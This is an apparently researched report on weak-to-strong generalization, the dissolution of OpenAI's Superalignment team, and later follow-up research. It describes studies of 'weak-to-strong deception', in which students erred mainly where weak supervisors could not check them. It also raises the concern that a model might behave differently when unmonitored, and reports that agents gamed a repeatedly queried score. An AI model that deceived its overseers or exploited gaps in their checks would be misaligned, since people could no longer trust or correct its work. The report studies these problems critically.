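The team saw this pattern in four image datasets. In Waterbirds, for example, the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, and in BFFHQ a person's gender is a misleading cue to their age. The team used five pretrained networks as teachers and students and trained only a classifier on top of each. When the teacher's data was heavily imbalanced, students outperformed their teachers on all four datasets if their own data was equally imbalanced, but the gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced. When the teacher's data was balanced, adding minority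 examples to the student's data helped. Accuracy on the worst-served group followed the same patterns on the three datasets where the researchers could define such a group. A student can therefore inherit unfairness between groups as well as a lower overall score.

Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't require anyone to mark which examples belong to the minority:

1. Train the student on the teacher's labels as usual.
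2. Keep only the examples on which the student is most confident.
3. Retrain the student on the teacher's labels for these examples, using a loss that is more forgiving of strong disagreement.

The new loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If p is 0.01, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6. With q at 0.5, the new loss is 1.8 and cannot exceed 2, so training pushes the student less strongly toward labels to which it gives a very low probability. The reverse KL loss that Yao and colleagues tested is also meant to keep the student from fitting unreliable labels too closely.

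The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, models and data mix. The three exceptions all occurred when the teacher's data was imbalanced and the student's was balanced. The average improvement over plain imitation ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. For the worst-served group, the average improvement was 21% on Waterbirds but only 4% on BFFHQ.

In that situation, picking confident examples raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for the new loss. It worked partly by dropping minority examples, which brought the mix of groups in the student's training data closer to the teacher's. This fits the theory, but it means the student trains on fewer examples from a group that was already underrepresented in the teacher's data. The experiments covered only images and did not include students that fine-tune the whole network.

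### Mistakes that the two models share

A student that would make the same mistake as its teacher cannot learn to correct it from the teacher's labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap.

Simply counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

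similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give each answer, not only their final choices, so it also captures similarities in how uncertain they are.

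Students gained more from weak-to-strong training when they were less similar to their teachers. This fits the theory that a student averages out its teacher's errors only where the two models rely on different features. The finding is a correlation, though, and dissimilar models may also differ in other ways that help the student.

Models that graded other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One of these judges, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. A developer who uses one AI system to supervise a similar one could therefore get both a smaller training gain and an overly generous evaluation.

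The researchers also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They recommend reporting this similarity and correcting for it. This could help a developer choose a better teacher, but it does not make an existing teacher and student less similar.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

A student can be more accurate than its teacher and still be less fair or easier to fool. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether a student picks up such properties along with the task. They used the Pythia family of language models and a separate dataset for each of four properties:

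| Property | What it means | How the researchers trained for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The model answers "yes" equally often for two groups of people | A penalty when the answers vary with group membership |
| Robustness to attack | Small, deliberate changes to a text do not change the answer | Training on altered texts as well as the originals |
| Robustness to unfamiliar text | A change of style does not change the answer | Random noise in the numbers that represent each word |
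| Privacy | One person's record has little effect on the trained model | A limit on each example's influence, plus random noise |

They compared three kinds of training. In the first, neither model was trained for the property. In the second, only the teacher was, and the student learned from the teacher's labels. In the third, both models were trained for it.

When neither model was trained for the property, the student improved little on its teacher. When both were, fairness and both kinds of robustness transferred much better, and the students often surpassed their teachers. There was no sign of a similar improvement in privacy.

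A plausible reason for the difference is that fairness and robustness are properties of a model's answers, so a teacher's labels can pass them on, while privacy depends on how much a model memorizes its training records. The student trains on records that the teacher did not use, and the teacher's labels don't prevent the student from memorizing them.

The best students were trained directly for fairness or robustness, so these properties did not come only from the teacher. This remedy helps less than it seems to, because a developer has to know which property to protect and be able to write it into the training objective. That is possible when the property is equal treatment of two known groups, but harder when the developer does not know what the teacher got wrong. Burns and colleagues described weak-to-strong learning as a particularly difficult case of removing bias from data because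 the bias is unknown.

### Mistakes where the teacher cannot check

Honesty is harder to test than fairness. Burns and colleagues define an honest model as one that reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true, so a wrong answer is dishonest only if the model believes it is wrong.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* tested for a similar problem, which it calls weak-to-strong deception. A deceptive student behaves well where its teacher can judge it but misbehaves elsewhere. The researchers used a weak teacher's labels to train students to prefer harmless responses, and added a second goal that conflicted with the first. In one version, training rewarded the student for strengthening its preference whenever it already preferred a harmful response. In the other, the student also learned from 4,000 correctly labeled examples of helpful responses.

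The second goal made students get some answers wrong that they had got right without it. The deception score is the share of these losses that fell on questions whose answers the strong model knew and the teacher did not. The researchers counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right response a probability of at least 0.75.

In reward modeling, with students of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. Scores rose with the student's strength and fell with the teacher's. The pattern was similar when the students learned from the teacher's choices without seeing its probabilities, and when the researchers changed the threshold for counting a model as knowing an answer. Among Llama models, the score rose with the student's capability even when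 its size stayed the same.

The researchers treat any score above zero as evidence of deception. That standard is too lenient, because some losses would fall by chance on questions that the student can answer and its teacher cannot. A stronger student can answer more of these questions, so its score would rise even if its losses were random. With GPT-2 XL as the teacher, the researchers found that the score rose faster than the share of such questions. This is better evidence that the losses were concentrated on those questions, but it does not show that the student was hiding anything.

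At least some of the losses can be explained more simply by the student's uncertainty. In one example, a user asks how to steal electricity. The teacher gave the harmless response a probability of 0.43, and the strong model trained on correct labels gave it 0.99. The student trained on the weak labels gave it 0.53, and adding the helpfulness goal lowered this to 0.30. The student was barely right before, so a small push was enough to change its answer. The teacher's labels are least informative on the questions it does not know, so a student trained on them may be easiest to mislead there. This explanation does not require the student to have worked out what the teacher could check.

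The researchers also measured errors without a second goal and again found them on questions that only the strong model could answer correctly. They acknowledged that in this case they could not tell deception from ordinary copying of bad labels. A small test of honesty, with helpfulness as the conflicting goal, used 400 training examples of unanswerable questions that the model should decline to answer. The results were similar, but the test measured where the errors fell, not what the student believed.

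Three remedies had limited success:

- Training the student only on labels that were correct and that the teacher was confident about did not lower the scores. This is consistent with the simpler explanation, since such training still gives the student little guidance on the questions the teacher does not know.
- Giving uncertain labels less weight made little difference. The weight was |2p − 1|, where p is the teacher's probability, so a label of 0.6 counted for 0.2 and a label of 0.95 counted for 0.9.
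- Having the teacher train a mid-sized model, which then trained the final student, lowered the scores consistently and improved accuracy. The scores still stayed well above zero.

Each result comes from a single training run because of the cost, so small differences between remedies may be due to chance. Even so, the tendency for errors to gather where the supervisor is weakest matters whatever its cause, because people checking a superhuman model's work would find fewer errors than the model made.

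### What tests with known answers leave unmeasured

All of these researchers could find the failures because they had the information needed to check the student. Calculating a deception score, for example, requires training both the teacher and the strong model on correct labels. On a task that nobody can judge, a developer would see only where the student disagrees with the labels it was trained on, and could not tell a corrected mistake from a new one. The developer could still measure fairness in the sense of equal "yes" rates, but a model can give two groups equal rates and be wrong about both.

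Known answers matter for choosing a remedy, as they did for choosing a training method. None of these studies measured whether a developer who could not check the answers would have chosen one that works.

No group here used human teachers, so imitation saliency also remains untested. A closer experiment would first train the student to predict a large sample of its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, and then measure how much of the gain remained. Researchers could test for pretraining leakage by removing examples of a skill from the pretraining text and checking whether weak labels can still bring out that skill. This would be expensive because it requires pretraining a strong model again for each skill.

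A test with known answers also measures how a student behaves when someone can check its work. Leike worried that a superhuman model could detect when people have to trust it without checking. The students in these experiments had no such cue and, as far as anyone has shown, no reason to act on one. A model that could detect when its work can be checked might pass all of these tests and then behave differently on work that people cannot judge.

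## What became of the program and of the work inside OpenAI after May 2024?

Leike, who had raised that worry, resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, only five months after launching the Fast Grants. Winners still got their money, but OpenAI does not appear to have held a second round. Its next large gift to outside alignment research came in February 2026, when it let a British government institute choose the projects.

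### Two dismissals in April

The first losses came in April 2024, the month Li and Arora received their award. According to *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024), OpenAI had by 12 April dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had helped to launch the grant program, and Pavel Izmailov, the second author of the weak-to-strong paper, who had since moved to research on reasoning. The Information, which broke the story, relied on one person with knowledge of the matter. That person said OpenAI accused both men of leaking, but it was not clear what they had supposedly leaked.

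Aschenbrenner later gave his own version in a podcast interview, which Transformer summarized in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to stop foreign actors from stealing its models, and had sent it to two or so board members after a security incident. OpenAI's HR department gave him a formal warning. Several months later, he said, OpenAI fired him over a different document, which he had shared with outside researchers. By his account, the company told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

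OpenAI considered one line in the second document, about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, to be sensitive. Aschenbrenner replied that the company had already published a similar timeline. He also said a lawyer had asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, so this part of the account comes only from him.

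### The end of the team

Sutskever had reportedly stopped leading the team months earlier. He voted as a board member in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, then publicly regretted it and left the board when Altman returned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said that Sutskever never came back to work and did not direct the team after Thanksgiving. If so, he was absent when the team released its paper and announced the grants in December.

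He announced his departure in mid-May, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). Leike's announcement followed immediately, on 14 May, and consisted of the words "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). He explained his decision in a series of posts on 17 May. Kahn dates the resignation to that Friday, but the earlier report had already quoted the announcement.

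Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, and that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that the team would no longer exist as a separate unit. It said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs. The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years.

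Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. They stressed rigorous testing and learning from evidence. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was currently building, and less on working out how to make future ones safe. Weak-to-strong generalization is research on making future models safe, so OpenAI could keep most of the team's staff and still give up much of its research program.

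### The dispute over computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power was the easiest to check, because OpenAI had promised the team a specific share. Kahn's sources said the team received less than that. It drew on OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

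One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team had managed to finish the weak-to-strong paper. Five sources said the problem got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, and thought only Sutskever had been influential enough to argue for the team's share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

All of them spoke anonymously. Some feared losing their jobs and others their equity, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never used it. Their claims deserve some caution because they are anonymous, though Leike made the central one under his own name. William Saunders, another former employee, told the US Senate in written testimony in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers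 had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024).

Five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked OpenAI whether it would honor the 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage it was spending on safety research, according to the letter published by Schatz's office. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman described the commitment as "at least 20%" of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company".

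Altman's description is broader than the original promise. Leike and Sutskever had promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". They called the new team the company's main basic research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so OpenAI was right that the promise had never been to the team alone. However, "safety efforts" covers much more than aligning superintelligence. It could include stopping today's chatbot from giving dangerous advice, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell the chatbot.

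The amount promised had also become less clear. OpenAI originally promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold, that amount would equal 4% of it. Altman's post left out the July 2023 limit and could be read as a promise of 20% of all OpenAI's computing power.

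Neither reply gave a figure for the computing power OpenAI had used so far. Because the promise runs for four years, the company could also say until mid-2027 that it still had time to keep it. The dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI had kept a promise it made when it launched the team, to support the team's goal, if the team received only a small part of the computing power before it was disbanded. Leike and most of Kahn's sources thought it had not. The wording of the announcement supports them on what the computing power was for, but not on who was supposed to get it.

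### Who took over

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, became responsible for research on the risks of more powerful models, according to a Wired report that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* summarizes. Schulman, whose title was head of alignment science, had previously co-led the team that refined the models behind ChatGPT. He also joined a new Safety and Security Committee, which Altman helped to lead. Fortune (2024) reported the committee's creation in late May. The committee was set up to make recommendations about OpenAI's projects, so it did not replace a research team.

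Schulman left the role after less than three months, moving in early August to Anthropic, a rival AI company that Leike had already joined. NBC DFW quotes him as saying that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", which contradicts Leike. They may have been describing different periods, since Schulman began leading the work after the reorganization. It is not clear who succeeded him.

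Other researchers left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by late August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists several who had left, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Counting Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Leike and Sutskever, seven of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left.

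The total is an estimate by one former employee, Kokotajlo. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman the company was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk, but did not address the number. Kokotajlo said some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, which would make any continuing work harder to see from outside.

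OpenAI has since reorganized several other teams with related names, including Mission Alignment, which was formed in September 2024. There is little reason to think this team inherited the research on how to supervise superhuman models. TNW's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) describes it as the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says its purpose was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team had only seven people when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026. According to Data Phoenix, a spokesperson called this a routine reorganization and said the members had gone on to similar work.

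A third group, AGI Readiness, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which tests whether models' capabilities pose catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that the researchers all report to Saachi Jain, its head of preparedness work (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Superalignment team had done different work, studying how to make a model do what people intend.

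### What OpenAI published from the team's projects

In the weeks after it dissolved the Superalignment team, OpenAI released several papers that list Leike as an author. Researchers must have done most of this work while the team still existed.

The best-known paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), concerns scalable oversight. The researchers used RLHF, with people rating the critiques, to train a language model to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. When the code contained naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critique to a human reviewer's 63% of the time. The model also found more bugs than paid reviewers did.

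However, the model sometimes invented bugs. A person working with it found about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. This directly addresses the weakness of RLHF that the team began with, because a person with a good critic can judge work that they could not judge unaided. It does not show that the approach extends to code that neither the person nor the critic understands.

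In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a strong model to write solutions to school math problems that a smaller model could check. They also trained it to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model, which then learned to catch them. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. Like the research on weak-to-strong generalization, the paper is about how a weaker supervisor can get reliable work from a stronger system, but here the weak model judged the strong model's work instead of supplying labels for it to imitate.

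In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, an interpretability paper, Gao and colleagues (2024) broke GPT-4's internal activity down into 16 million features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. These three papers covered two of the main subjects on the grant program's list, but none followed up on the experiments by Burns and colleagues.

### The grants without the team

The grants continued after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. The University of Virginia and the University of Oxford announced theirs four and six months later, and both described money that was still to be spent. So OpenAI honored at least these awards after most of the people who had launched the program had left.

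Less is known about the contact with OpenAI's researchers that was supposed to come with the grants. Burns, Leike and Aschenbrenner, who knew the weak-to-strong problem and the program best, had all left OpenAI by the end of August. OpenAI may have found other people to advise recipients, but there is no public account of whether the planned office hours took place or who ran them.

The rest of the program's history is mostly a blank:

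- It is not publicly known whether all 50 projects were finished. At least the work by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan appeared, but without a list of winners nobody outside OpenAI can count the others.
- There is no sign that OpenAI renewed the one-year fellowship for graduate students, as it had hoped to do if things went well. It is also unclear how many students received one.
- There is no sign of a second round of grants. OpenAI had never promised one.

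Two-year projects that started in autumn 2024 could have continued until about now, so some results may still be unpublished.

The lack of a second round is consistent with the team's dissolution, but may have another cause. Reading 2,700 proposals takes a lot of expert time, and the people best qualified to do it had left. The program may also have been planned as a single round that relied on Schmidt's share of the money.

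### Funding through other organizations

OpenAI continued to fund outside research. Since late 2023 it had also supported the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million that it set up with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund covers safety research in general, including independent tests of what models can do.

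In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. The project had started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from backers that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric Schmidt and his wife. Contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others brought the total to £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI.

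The UK AI Security Institute, not OpenAI, picks the projects. In the first round, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won funding, so the success rate was at most 7.5%, about four times the rate for the Fast Grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that OpenAI's money does not influence the selection and only increases the number of projects the fund can support.

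This removes an awkward feature of the 2023 program, in which OpenAI chose who would study its own systems. It also means OpenAI no longer steers outside researchers toward its own questions.

The second new program is the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 6 April. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and can work in Berkeley at Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers. They must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

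| | Superalignment Fast Grants | Alignment Project | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement | December 2023 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Money | $10 million, part of it from Eric Schmidt | £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | Not stated |
| Typical award | $100,000 to $2 million, or $150,000 for a graduate student | £50,000 to £1 million | A monthly stipend, amount not stated |
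| Duration | One to two years | Not stated | Under five months |
| Who chooses | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute, with outside reviewers | OpenAI |
| Awards | 50 of about 2,700 proposals | 60 of more than 800 applications | Not stated |
| Subjects named | Weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight and others | Mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science, cryptography and others | Safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents, severe misuse and others |

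OpenAI may have put more of its own money into the 2026 gift than into the Fast Grants, although the gift looks smaller. If the unsourced claim that Schmidt provided at least half of the $10 million is right, OpenAI contributed $5 million or less in 2023.

The subjects OpenAI funded changed more than the amount of money. In 2023, it invited academics to work on the same problem as its own team, using its code and its measure of success. In its 2026 announcement, OpenAI says that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders are more useful for theoretical and exploratory work, especially ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working.

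The funded projects match that description. A team led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep an AI system under control, and a Stanford group is trying to make training outcomes more predictable. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Neither OpenAI nor the institute names weak-to-strong generalization as a priority, though a mathematician who wanted to work on it could have applied under learning theory.

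The fellowship is closer to the Fast Grants in that OpenAI chooses the people and mentors them. But it lasts only five months, a short time to enter a new field, while the 2023 program gave graduate students a year. The fellowship's subjects also lean toward problems with current systems, such as misuse and AI agents that take many steps with little human supervision. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that Anthropic runs a similar program and that OpenAI did not explain how the fellows' findings would affect its product decisions. The first cohort is still working, so there are no results to judge.

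### Whether OpenAI still works on the problem

OpenAI's recent announcements offer little evidence either way. On 10 November 2026, none of the nine newest entries on its *Safety* news page mentioned weak-to-strong generalization in the title. The entries included updated rules for how its models should behave, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and an explanation of how it detects misalignment in its most advanced models.

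Those nine entries cover only about five weeks, and OpenAI lists research separately. Companies now publish much less about how they train their models, so technical work on training methods would often appear in a paper or not at all. A team could also be using the idea under another name. Any model that learns from a weaker model's judgments, as happens with some AI-written feedback, raises the same question of whether it will copy the weaker model's mistakes.

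OpenAI has not kept a public team devoted to weak-to-strong generalization, has barely updated the code it released, and has not offered outsiders money specifically to study the problem since the Fast Grants. Several of the people who wrote the original paper continued to work on the question after leaving OpenAI.

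## Who continued the research, and what is it used for now?

At least four of the twelve people who wrote OpenAI's paper have since worked at Anthropic, and the most ambitious follow-up experiments came from there. One removed the weak teacher. Another used weak-to-strong generalization to test whether AI agents can do alignment research, which the Superalignment team had hoped to hand over to AI. University researchers have continued to work on the theory.

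### Where the authors went

Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* He still hopes to build an AI system that can do this research, which he considers "much easier" than aligning a superhuman system directly. In January he conceded that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman. Kirchner co-authored both 2026 Anthropic experiments described below.

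Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models. He left within a week, and accounts of the reason differ. Sources told Mitchell (2026) that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration at the time (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*).

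Izmailov worked on OpenAI's o1 reasoning models and then on Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to his speaker biography for ICLR's *Keynote 6* (2025). On his website, he describes himself as an assistant professor at New York University and a researcher at Anthropic. Of the others, Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, and Bowen Baker and Leo Gao were still publishing with OpenAI colleagues in 2025.

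### Training without a weak teacher

Burns had suggested that weak labels only tell a strong model which of its existing abilities to use. If so, a developer might not need them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a pretrained model label its own training data. The paper, whose 15 authors include Burns and Leike, describes the method as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak human supervision.

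The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together. Take four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. That rules out some sets of labels, but a model could still mark 2 and 3 as true without contradicting itself. ICM therefore also measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. Someone who calls honesty more harmless than lying will probably also call correct code the more harmless option, so marking 2 and 4 as true makes the labels easier to predict from each other.

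ICM combines the two requirements in one score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The researchers usually started with α at 50. If the model gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other three, the log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, they sum to −2.77. With α at 50, the first set scores about 118 points higher.

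Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It labels a few examples, usually eight, at random.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, it replaces them with the consistent pair that scores highest.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with probability e^(change/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

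A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from its random starting labels. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the chosen labels.

They tested this with Llama 3 models, comparing the model's own labels with labels from GPT-4o and with labels from people or answer keys. The figures are accuracies after fine-tuning:

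| Task | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one person's label for each) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

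The last task is closest to the situation Burns and colleagues had in mind, because the model is much better at it than people are. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on a sample of 100 test questions. If the annotators count as the weak supervisor, the model recovered about 96% of the gap between their accuracy and the strong ceiling without using any of their labels.

The model's own labels contained mistakes, but these did little harm. The models did substantially worse with labels that were equally accurate but had randomly placed errors. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task.

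Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant with their reward model, a step that Burns and colleagues had left out of their reward modeling experiments. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant in the same way from human labels made to Anthropic's production standards. The two scored about the same on average, but the one trained on Claude's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

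This result is encouraging, but a reward model for Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, not people. If that model made the same mistakes as the unsupervised reward model, the comparison would not have revealed them.

### What the teacher was for

A model can only bring out a concept that it already has and that stands out to it. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun generally has nothing to do with how good a poem is. Even a bad teacher who knew about the preference would have given the model some useful information.

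Without a teacher, the model can no longer copy a teacher's mistakes, but it also has no teacher to show it what is wanted, so it may settle on the wrong concept. The researchers expect people to stay involved by writing the principles that a model should follow and checking that it has interpreted them as intended. This check brings back the original difficulty, because people would again have to judge work they may not understand.

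*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theory paper, helps explain why such methods can work. Many different sets of labels may be compatible with what a developer knows. The paper argues that choosing the most coherent set means choosing the one that is simplest for the pretrained model, which has learned from far more text than any task could supply. This argument gives little reason to expect correct labels if a wrong answer is simpler for the model.

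Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for conditions under which this happens. Fabien Roger, who had worked on ICM, was one of the authors. They tried several unsupervised methods, along with methods that train a model on easy examples and hope that it will do well on hard ones. Their tests reproduced three features of real data that standard benchmarks often lack:

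- Something in the data stands out more than the truth. In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem. In another, statements could be sorted by accuracy or by political leaning.
- One answer is much more common than the other. The researchers trained detectors of malicious computer commands on data in which 99% or all of the examples were safe.
- Some questions have no definite answer. They mixed math solutions with political opinions, which a good method should rate with low confidence.

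No method did reliably well on any of the three. When the data had a more prominent feature than the one the prompt asked about, most methods found the prominent one. For example, models could sort statements by political leaning much better than by accuracy. Combining methods helped only partly. The researchers used a substitute for ICM that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy, so the result probably applies to ICM too, though they did not test ICM directly.

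### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents looked for better weak-to-strong methods. Wen and colleagues, this time including Kirchner as well as Leike, used a Qwen teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 4 billion. The models had to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. In OpenAI's experiments, plain imitation of the teacher had done worst on this kind of task.

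Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. These were plain imitation, training only on labels the teacher was confident about, a simple form of unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own computing environment, the researchers' code for the existing methods, and a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using the model's internal workings or reweighting the data. The agents chose their own experiments and shared results and code with each other. They had no correct labels, but they could send their predictions to a server that returned the PGR. In five more days, or about 800 hours of combined work, they raised the PGR to 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22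 per hour of agent work.

Even without separate directions, the agents reached almost three times the human score, but they soon converged on the same few ideas and made much less progress than with them. Prescribing a fixed research procedure also hurt, because it kept the agents from running quick tests of an idea before committing to it.

The comparison with people is not quite even, because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could build on that work and invent new ones. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, so a method could look good partly because they had tried many and kept the best. The researchers acknowledge that their test set had in effect become part of the search, so the 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new data of the same kind.

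They describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| PGR | What the method does |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | Finds a direction inside the strong model that separates true from false statements, gives more weight to labels that agree with it, then adjusts the student so that its answers are confident and stay the same when the two responses swap places |
| 0.78 | Estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and corrects the labels |
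| 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best match the strong model's own way of grouping them |
| 0.68 | Trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them |
| 0.62 | Measures how quickly the student learns each example and softens the labels it learns slowly |

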